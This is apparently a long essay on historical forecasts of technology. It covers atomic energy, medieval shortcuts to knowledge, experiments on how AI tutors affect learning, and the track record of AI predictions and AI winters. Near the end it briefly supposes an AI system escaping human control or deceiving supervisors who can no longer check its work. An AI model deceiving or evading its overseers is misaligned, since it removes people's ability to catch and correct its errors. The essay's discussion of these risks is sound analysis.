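| Source of the figure | Uranium-235 for one bomb | Explosion, in tons of TNT | Cost of the uranium plants |
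|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, Paris, May 1939 | 44 tons, or 13 with a shell to reflect neutrons | No figure | No figure |
| Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Birmingham, 1940 | "a pound or two" | Several thousand | No figure |
| MAUD committee, London, July 1941 | 10 kg | 3,600 | $20 million |
| Hiroshima bomb, August 1945 | About 51 kg, in 64 kg of enriched uranium | About 13,000 | At least $870 million |

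Perrin's estimate was hundreds of times too high. The British scientists on the MAUD committee were right that a bomb was feasible, but they underestimated the cost of the plants by a factor of more than 40. The huge factory Bohr had predicted took about 0.4 per cent of American national income at its peak.

The Americans had a working bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and worked on it seriously only in the last three. They spent $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of their war spending. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once and about 140,000 within five months. The Nagasaki bomb, three days later, killed about 60 per cent as many.

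All five major powers in the war started work on atomic weapons, but only the United States built one before the war ended. German scientists mismeasured graphite, which can slow neutrons down in a reactor, and never found the error. In Washington, Lyman Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, filed away Britain's MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, until Mark Oliphant flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have had a bomb during the war without British help.

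### What contemporaries could know

In 2015 Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with the risks of AI. She was checking the story that he foresaw nuclear weapons and acted successfully to reduce the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which lists her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them, supports the claim that he foresaw the weapons. According to the report, Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in a war with Germany. He had little precedent to go on. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises her study as finding that the nuclear threat was fairly novel.

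The second half of the story is weaker. Grace finds it unclear whether Szilard meant his patent to hide the chain reaction or to alert the military, and it did neither. Szilard later said he wanted the patent kept quiet because he had read Wells. He did persuade many physicists to withhold results, but Joliot-Curie refused, and in April 1939 his team published its count of the neutrons from fission. Within days, German officials held a secret meeting about uranium, and British scientists were urging their government to act.

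Szilard also helped Einstein write to President Roosevelt that August. Grace doubts that the committee Roosevelt then set up had much to do with the later rush to build a bomb. Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the American government involved, but Ord's figures support Grace's doubt. The programme spent only about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

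Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, were both well informed but read the same evidence differently. When Szilard first asked him to keep quiet about chain reactions, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord points out that they were using the same word for two different rules. Fermi's rule guards against false alarms, and Szilard's guards against missed warnings. With Hitler in power, a missed warning would have been far worse than a delay to some journal articles, and in March Fermi agreed to hold back his papers for a while.

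On 25 January 1939, Szilard told Lewis Strauss, a New York banker, that he doubted nuclear power would be profitable. He thought fission might supply radioactive materials for medicine and, unfortunately, atomic bombs. This was a better forecast than most, and he reached it by judging the promise and the danger separately.

### "Too cheap to meter"

By 1954 Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the American bomb programme and civilian reactor development. That September he told science writers in New York that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected an end to famine, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. Seventy years later, Altman applied the phrase to intelligence.

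People still argue about what Strauss meant. Some of his defenders say he was thinking of fusion, the joining of hydrogen into helium that Aston had described, and could not say so because the AEC's research on it was secret. Badash and colleagues think he meant the output of nuclear power plants and add that he often repeated the claim. The speech slightly supports their reading, because just before the famous line Strauss listed what scientists had achieved in fifteen years, which is about how long they had known of fission. Even if he meant fusion, his forecast was wrong, since no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

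The AEC's planning forecasts are a better test of the industry's promises than one hopeful line in a speech. In the early 1970s the agency expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000, but just over 100 were running that year. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Regulators tightened their rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered.

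In 2025 the United States had about 94 working reactors, which supplied a little under a fifth of its electricity. Nuclear power supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, though France gets around two thirds of its electricity from reactors. The industry is large, but it hasn't turned the world into the Garden of Eden that Soddy imagined.

The newest American reactors, two at Vogtle in Georgia, show why cheap fuel did not lead to cheap power. They started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion, more than double the first estimate. If the owners need a return of 7 per cent a year, they must collect about $2.45 billion annually. The two reactors can generate about 18 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so construction adds nearly 14 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. The uranium adds less than a cent, so even free fuel would have made little difference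 to the bill. Vogtle is an expensive example, and older reactors whose owners recovered the building costs long ago run far more cheaply.

### The same physics under different conditions

The promise and the danger of atomic energy both depended on getting k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, up to 1 or above, but their other requirements had little in common. To provide electricity "too cheap to meter", engineers would have had to hold k at 1 for decades in hundreds of plants and sell the power for less than power from coal and gas. Demand would also have had to keep growing, and the public would have had to tolerate the plants. The bomb required k well above 1 for only a fraction of a second, and a single wartime government willing to spend almost anything to build it.

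The atomic bomb did not have to be cheap to be dangerous. According to Ord, plutonium has about three million times the explosive power of TNT, weight for weight, but there was no comparable gain per dollar. One more bomb of the Nagasaki type probably cost more than the same explosive power in TNT. Anyone who had promised cheap explosives would have been as wrong as Strauss, but the bomb would still have devastated Nagasaki.

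Some of the warnings were exaggerated too. In May 1939 William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles across. In 1942 Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues did calculations that convinced them, and Teller, that it could not happen. Ord is less comfortable with this episode than most people who tell it, because wartime secrecy ruled out any outside check. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, miscalculated a hydrogen bomb test, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected.

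### One momentous case

The single case of atomic energy refutes the rule that a technology which disappoints its promoters cannot do great harm. To show how often disappointment and harm go together, we would have to count other cases, including dull ones. People study the atom because it turned out to be momentous. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, but that promise came to nothing, did little damage, and is now almost forgotten.

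People who study AI policy also often look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that do this, including Grace's and Ord's. Ord warns against basing expectations too closely on the bomb, and suggests comparing it with radar, the sequencing of the human genome and the slower progress of semiconductors.

He also names the war as a major difference between the bomb and newer technologies. Hahn and Strassmann split uranium nine months before war began in Europe, and many of the scientists who built the bomb did so because they feared Hitler would get one first. In peacetime, governments might have left uranium research to universities for years. The six and a half years from fission to Hiroshima are therefore a poor guide to how quickly any other danger would arrive.

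## Do old warnings about shortcuts to knowledge apply to AI?

Some promises of limitless power concern knowledge rather than gold or energy. People have warned against shortcuts to learning for more than two thousand years, and their warnings apply quite directly to AI, since most people want answers from it. One common warning is that the shortcut doesn't work. Another is that it works, but the person who takes it loses judgement, skill or independence.

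### The *Ars notoria*

The *Ars notoria*, or notory art, is a Latin book of ritual magic that circulated from the thirteenth century. It promised scholars knowledge of the subjects taught at medieval universities, which normally took years of expensive study. Lawrence-Mathers (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Ars Notoria and the Promise of Instant Knowledge*, counts 56 surviving manuscripts. The oldest dates from about 1225 and may come from the university town of Bologna. The text is anonymous and is presented as wisdom that God revealed to King Solomon.

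The user began with prayers for memory, intelligence and eloquence, which he repeated on eight set days of a lunar month. Then he turned to the individual subjects. Grammar had three diagrams full of shapes and mostly unintelligible words. For the first fourteen days, he looked at one diagram twelve times and recited its words twenty-four times. He then added a second, looking at each diagram twenty times and reciting the words thirty times, and on the last two days he used all three. During the first fortnight he also had to open some grammar books and glance at them. A month of reciting Latin, with some looking at grammar books, might well teach someone a little Latin, which may have helped the book's reputation.

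Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of the time, condemned the notory art in his *Summa theologiae* as "both unlawful and futile" (CCEL translation, *Whether it be unlawful to practice the observances of the magic art*). He agreed that knowledge is a good thing to want. But he argued that staring at shapes and muttering strange words can't cause knowledge, so they must be signals to someone. God instituted the sacraments as signs but not these, so Aquinas concluded that they were meant for demons, which made the art unlawful.

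Aquinas's case for calling the ars notoria futile depends less on demons. He argues that people naturally learn by discovery and instruction, and the art uses neither, so its users must be waiting for God or a demon to put the knowledge into their minds. God did this for Solomon, but he does it when he chooses, not in return for a ritual. Aquinas thought demons cannot enlighten an intellect. The blog post *Thomas Aquinas on Ars Notoria* (2024) takes his basic principle to be that a way of acquiring knowledge must suit the intellect, and says his short discussion strongly influenced the Church's later condemnations.

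Aquinas allowed one exception, that demons might be able to put some of the teachings of the sciences into words. He set this aside because users of the art wanted to understand geometry without anyone explaining it to them.

### John of Morigny

John of Morigny, a French Benedictine monk, took up the *Ars notoria* in about 1300 while studying at Orléans, because he could not afford all the books and lectures he needed. He also used it to teach his younger sister Latin. After he followed one ritual for a lunar month, three figures, whom he first took for the Trinity, appeared to him in a vision and ordered him to continue for eight more days. In later visions, arrogant figures demanded that he worship them, and he gradually decided that the beautiful prayers concealed invocations to demons. According to Lawrence-Mathers, he still found it almost impossible to stop using the *Ars notoria*.

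John then wrote a replacement that he believed was safe. Its core prayers date from between 1301 and 1308, according to the publisher's account of the modern edition, *Liber florum celestis doctrine / The Flowers of Heavenly Teaching* (2015). In 1315, critics whom John called "Barking Dogs" attacked the book's diagrams for looking too much like necromancy, and in 1323 the authorities in Paris burned the book. A chronicle of the burning claimed that it also offered riches, honours and pleasures, which it did not (Fanger, *Rewriting Magic*, 2015). But more than twenty copies survive across Europe, and most of those Fanger describes have their owners' names written into the prayers.

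John's learning is no evidence that the rituals worked. Lawrence-Mathers thinks he abandoned his official course for the *Ars notoria*, but Fanger notes that he held an advanced degree in canon law, so he must have done a good deal of ordinary study at some point. Nobody could know how much he would have learned without the book.

Later editors produced shorter and less demanding versions, and printers sold the text in English. Lawrence-Mathers suggests that it appealed to people who could not afford university. In Anastasi's interview with her, *The Magic Books* (2026), she says that concern about forbidden questions grew as literacy spread and print made books cheaper, because ordinary people had begun to ask them too. Some of the hostility to shortcuts was probably directed at the ordinary people who used them.

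### Plato and Faust

Plato described how a shortcut to knowledge can work and still do harm. In the *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who presents his invention of writing to King Thamus as "an elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories. He adds that reading a great deal without instruction will give them "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". He does not deny that writing can store what people know.

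In Plato's account, Socrates himself also complains that written words seem intelligent, but a reader who questions them gets only the same words back. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which makes the worry about apparent wisdom more serious. Someone who had only read a scroll would be stuck when a listener asked for an explanation, whereas someone with a chatbot can get the explanation from it too.

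In Marlowe's version of the Faust story, *The Tragical History of Doctor Faustus*, printed in 1604, Faustus is a scholar who has mastered logic, medicine, law and theology and is bored with them all. He signs away his body and soul in return for twenty-four years of service from the devil Mephistophilis, and hopes that spirits will "resolve me of all ambiguities". He spends some of that time on pranks, such as stealing the Pope's dinner. When he asks about the planets, Mephistophilis tells him only what every first-year student knows, and Faustus complains that his own servant could settle such "slender trifles". When he asks who made the world, Mephistophilis refuses to answer, because he serves Lucifer and the answer is "against our kingdom". The service Faustus traded his soul for is partly a disappointment.

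Goethe's *Faust*, published in two parts in 1808 and 1832, turns the pact into a bet. Faust loses if he is ever so content with a moment that he asks it to stay. In the prologue, which the document collection GHDI reproduces in English, God allows Mephistopheles to tempt him and remarks that "Man still must err, while he doth strive". Angels rescue this Faust in the end, even though an old couple die when Mephistopheles and his men drive them off land that Faust wants.

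Marlowe and Goethe chose how their Faust plays end, so neither play is evidence of the harm a shortcut to knowledge does. But the plays do suggest checking whether the user is becoming dependent on a helper who answers to someone else, and whether what benefits the user harms other people.

### Which warning applies to AI?

The old warning that shortcuts to knowledge do not work has little force against AI in general. A month with the *Ars notoria* gave a student no proof of a theorem and no diagnosis, while AI systems produce usable proofs and diagnoses every day. These systems put the teachings of the sciences into words, as Aquinas allowed that demons might do, and he considered instruction a natural way to learn. His objection still holds against anyone who thinks that having an answer is the same as understanding it.

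The warning also still applies to the errors AI systems make, and there the user's own skill matters. Suppose a system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases and its user catches a fraction *c* of those mistakes. The share of cases in which a mistake gets through is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

If an AI system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the user catches 80 per cent of its mistakes, 2 per cent of cases go wrong. If a better system is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but the user has lost the ability to check it and catches nothing, 2 per cent of cases still go wrong, so the better system has not reduced the errors that get through. These figures are invented, but they show why losing the skill to check matters most while the system is good enough to trust but still makes mistakes.

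Whether people do lose skill, or fail to gain it, is something researchers can measure.

### An experiment in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that gave AI tutors to high-school mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in a large Turkish school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. The students were in grades nine to eleven, and the experiment covered four ninety-minute sessions.

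One group practised with "GPT Base", an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Everyone then took a test without AI.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with control | Later test without AI, compared with control |
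|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the control group, so if that group averaged 60 marks on the test, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. The system also often gave wrong answers, so its errors may have caused some of the damage. Today's systems make such errors far less often in school mathematics.

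The students judged their own learning poorly, which is close to what Thamus feared. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test.

GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most of the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised on their own did as well on the test as those who used it. The users' much higher practice grades therefore did not show that they had learned more, and a school that judged the software by homework marks would have been misled.

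The experiment measured how well students learned a few topics over four sessions. It did not test whether they lost skills they already had or whether the gap would have lasted until the following year.

### Programmers, doctors and teachers

Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with a programming library new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference could easily have been chance. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who handed it the whole job, but they chose how to work, so they may have been keener to learn. The study is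 small, but Anthropic sells coding assistants and had no obvious reason to want this result.

The best-known evidence about AI's effect on skills people already had comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. That is a fall of about a fifth, and patients suffer the consequences. However, the study compared two periods, and other things, such as the doctors' workload, may also have changed.

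Teachers' use of AI may do similar harm to their pupils. FutureEd reports on a 2026 draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by a team that includes Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors. The study followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of Turkish private schools. Sungu suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the material isn't good enough as a result. In a smaller study of trainee chemistry teachers, *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, the group without AI designed better lessons, but the group with AI finished with a better attitude to learning. FutureEd also covers *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026. One of its researchers worries that students' "cognitive surrender" to AI may extend well beyond mathematics. Neither this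 paper nor the draft on teachers has been peer reviewed yet.

Other experiments found gains. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in a lively, well-designed class and another at home with an AI tutor they had built to lead students through each problem step by step. The students typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to receive mathematics hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints.

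Some of the more encouraging evidence is weak. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant, and diligent students may have been more likely to use the tutor.

The results are fairly consistent if learning depends on who does the thinking. Students and programmers who could get a finished answer tended to learn less, while those who received hints or guided steps learned as much as others or more. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reached a similar conclusion about disadvantaged students, whose AI mentor was not allowed to do their work for them. A more powerful model may not help much by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant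 difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and the stronger ChatGPT-4. Using AI can therefore reduce learning, but the effect depends heavily on how people design and use the tool. Nobody has followed users long enough to know what ten years of use would do.

### Writing, print and calculators

Similar warnings about earlier tools were partly right, although people often answer warnings about AI by saying the earlier ones were wrong. Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia from the 1930s. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), he described how they could compose for hours as they performed, without a fixed text. Singers who began learning songs from printed books memorised the words instead and lost the ability to compose. Thamus, the king who objects to writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*, was right that people who rely on it stop training their memories, but we know of his objection only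 because Plato wrote it down. Writing also made it possible to keep laws and build on other people's proofs, and almost nobody would give it up to regain the skills lost to it.

In 1477 Hieronimo Squarciafico, an Italian scholar who worked with printers, complained that having so many books made people less studious. Print did put scribes out of work, and elaborate methods of memorising gradually went out of fashion. But it also made books cheap, which would have solved John of Morigny's original problem of not being able to afford them.

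The effects of calculators are better documented. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally improved at pencil-and-paper work. In fourth grade, however, when children are about nine or ten and still learning basic arithmetic, sustained use seemed to hold them back. Adults also stopped working out square roots by hand, and few regret losing that skill.

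This history is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a disaster, but a weaker reason to expect AI to turn out equally well. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its users lose little by being unable to check it, and they still have to decide which sum to do. An AI system makes mistakes, and it can also make that decision for them. People also tend to remember the mistaken warnings about tools that later proved useful, which makes past critics look more foolish than they were.

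### From lost skills to catastrophe

The experiments support the concern that people who let AI do the work while they are learning may end up less able to do it themselves or to notice when the AI is wrong, and that they may not realise it. Schools and employers can respond by testing people without AI and by choosing tools that make users do some of the thinking. They can also decide that some skills are no longer worth keeping, though a hospital should be slower to decide this about finding tumours than a school should be about long division.

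None of this helps us much to judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone to kill thousands of people. That depends on what the systems can do, what they or their users try to do, and whether anyone can stop them, none of which is measured by a mathematics test taken without AI. Good results for learning wouldn't be reassuring either, since an excellent tutor could still help someone to make a weapon. The one real connection is that people who supervise AI are more likely to miss a dangerous mistake or a deliberate deception if they lose the skill to check its work. But this could lead to catastrophe only if the system were also capable of enormous harm, and the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

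One of the main disagreements about advanced AI systems is whether their aims will be opposed to ours, and the Faust story can't settle it. Marlowe's audience knew from the start that Mephistophilis wanted Faustus's soul, because he says so, and the story ends with the devil collecting what he is owed. Anyone who uses it to show that AI systems will have opposing aims has already assumed that they are like the devil in this respect.

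## What does the record of AI's promoters and doubters show?

AI has its own history of failed promises, which resemble today's promises more closely than the alchemists' did. Since the 1950s, eminent researchers have predicted that machines would soon match the human mind. Others predicted that this would take a long time or never happen, and their forecasts deserve the same scrutiny.

### Promises with dates attached

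At a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told the Operations Research Society of America that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The published version of the talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech.

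Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that the chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That was forty years after the talk instead of ten. The theorem took almost as long, if we count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996. Psychology never developed as Simon expected. He had some evidence for his optimism, including his own program, which found proofs in logic, and another program that played decent checkers, but he warned his audience that such successes were still very few.

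In a 1965 book, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960. He also thinks people exaggerate it, because Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. This context softens the forecast about employment. It does little to defend the claim about what machines would be technically able to do, which was plainly false twenty years later, whether counted from 1960 or 1965.

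Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is vague, but the prediction was wrong even if he meant thirty years. In 1997 the best chess player in the world was a machine, but it could do almost nothing except play chess.

The perceptron, a simple learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed, attracted even larger claims. On 8 July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The story followed a demonstration in which a computer had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt (1958) himself promised a machine "capable of perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training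 or control", and said it would soon exist.

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Creative Computing (1984) said these machines would converse in ordinary language, learn, and make decisions. *Aim of the Project*, a technical account of the programme, gives a narrower goal, running logical inference on many processors at once. In October 1989 the Japanese showed their work to American scientists and reporters near Chicago, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the programme had gone in a very different direction from the one its founders expected. It ended in 1992 after spending 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Thayer Watkins, drawing on a newspaper report from that year, says it trained hundreds and perhaps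 thousands of engineers, which is a real benefit but not the conversing computer that Creative Computing had predicted.

Elon Musk made one of the clearest failed predictions of the 2010s. In April 2019 he told Tesla's investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road". At the end of 2020 Tesla had none. It started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been carrying the public around Phoenix without drivers since October 2020. So the technology Musk described did work, but on a far smaller scale and from a company that had promised less.

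### AI winters

When AI fails to deliver what was promised, funding often collapses. Researchers call this an AI winter. The phrase comes from a 1984 panel discussion, held near the height of a boom, where the AI scientist Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to restrain their claims so that an "AI winter" would not happen.

People usually date the first winter to about 1973. That year the British government's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. He concluded that no part of the field had yet had "the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possibilities can manage a toy problem, but the number of possibilities multiplies with every step it looks ahead. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *n*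 moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining about

35<sup>*n*</sup>

positions. For four moves this is 1.5 million, and for eight it is more than 2 trillion. Lighthill was right that faster computers alone would not get far against numbers like these. As Muehlhauser recounts, the British government went on to end support for AI research in all but two universities, and the American defence research agency cut its funding at about the same time.

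American funders had already turned against two branches of the field. In 1966 an official committee reported that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of doing so, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what simple perceptrons cannot do.

One of these limits is easy to show. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose we want it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the machine must stay off, so *t* can't be negative. Each input alone must switch the machine on, so the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> must both be greater than *t*. With both inputs on, the machine must stay off, so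 *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> can't be greater than *t*. But two numbers that are each greater than *t* add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t* since *t* isn't negative, so no choice of weights will work.

Research money for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing. The proof is correct, but it covers only machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Networks with several layers can do the task easily, and in the 1980s researchers popularized a method of training them. Today's language models are enormous networks with many layers. The people who stopped funding perceptrons in 1969 were right about that machine's limits but badly underestimated where the research could lead.

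A second boom began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One that configured computer orders for the manufacturer DEC was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank as companies found that the systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases. Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products like these, so it is weak evidence about how people forecast human-level AI.

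The AI winters are also less clear-cut than their name suggests. Most accounts put the first winter in the decade from 1975 to 1985, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called "boomtimes". A fall in funding shows that funders were disappointed, but work that disappoints funders can later turn out to matter.

### How common was the early optimism?

We can't infer what most researchers believed from a handful of famous quotations. Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that the best-known examples make it look worse than it was. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast. The skeptical majority may have kept quiet while the optimists wrote.

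The worst quotation may be false. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald", which makes a misquotation more plausible. By 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, was giving a more cautious estimate of "five to 500 years".

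The best early evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent within twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent later. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's forecast period ended in 2022, when AI systems could write fluent prose but still failed at many things any adult can do. A majority was therefore too optimistic, but the largest single group was the most cautious one, even a year before Lighthill's report came out.

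### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to measure the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected for what is now MIRI. Of these, 95 gave some date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the named year if the forecaster gave it a 50 per cent chance.

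The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed the same pattern as the rest. Only 12 of 55 forecasters named a year within five years of their own expected death, so the data did not support the popular joke that experts always expect AI just in time to save their own lives.

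The most quoted finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data did not identify which forecasters were experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others counted as experts in some rows and as laymen in others. Grace and her colleagues had sorted the forecasters into four rough groups, the closest they could get to separating experts from others, and Armstrong calculated new figures for these groups.

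| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ after all, though Armstrong calls the data very sparse. People who work on AGI are about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it within 10 to 25 years. They may know more, but it is at least as likely that people who think AGI is near choose to work on it. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but kept the paper's broader conclusion that experts are bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that they still contradict one another, that many of their past forecasts have failed, and that nobody gets the regular feedback needed to improve.

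The collection has problems too. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 all gave a shorter time to AI than the typical 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6 per cent, so the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Muehlhauser notes that about 70 per cent of the 65 came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, or one man's series of interviews, so MIRI's contractors may have collected the predictions that were easiest to find.

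A bigger difficulty is that until human-level AI exists, a prediction of when it will arrive can only be shown to be too early. A 1970 prediction that it would come by 1990 has already failed, while a 1970 prediction that it would take three hundred years can't be shown wrong until it arrives. Every failed date so far is therefore too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters were far too pessimistic. Half the predictions in the AI Impacts collection say human-level AI won't become more likely than not until 2037 or later. If it came in 2030, those predictions would all have been too late, and some of the promoters would have to be counted among the doubters.

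### The doubters' record

We can judge doubters fairly only on questions that already have an answer, and their record on those is mixed. Some argued badly. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, claimed in 1961 that a theorem in logic made machine intelligence impossible, without explaining why the theorem didn't rule out human intelligence too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better, and Muehlhauser judges his 1965 criticism largely correct about the methods of the time.

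Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was an even better forecaster. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple job that anyone can describe. That is a fair description of a modern neural network. Two years later he wrote, again correctly, that he expected no spectacular results from artificial neurons for a decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. Shannon limited his doubts to particular methods and a particular period, as Rutherford could have done with atomic energy.

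Recent sceptics have more often been wrong because they underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best system at the time solved about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters expected roughly 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the second figure surprisingly high. A Google system scored 50 per cent in June 2022.

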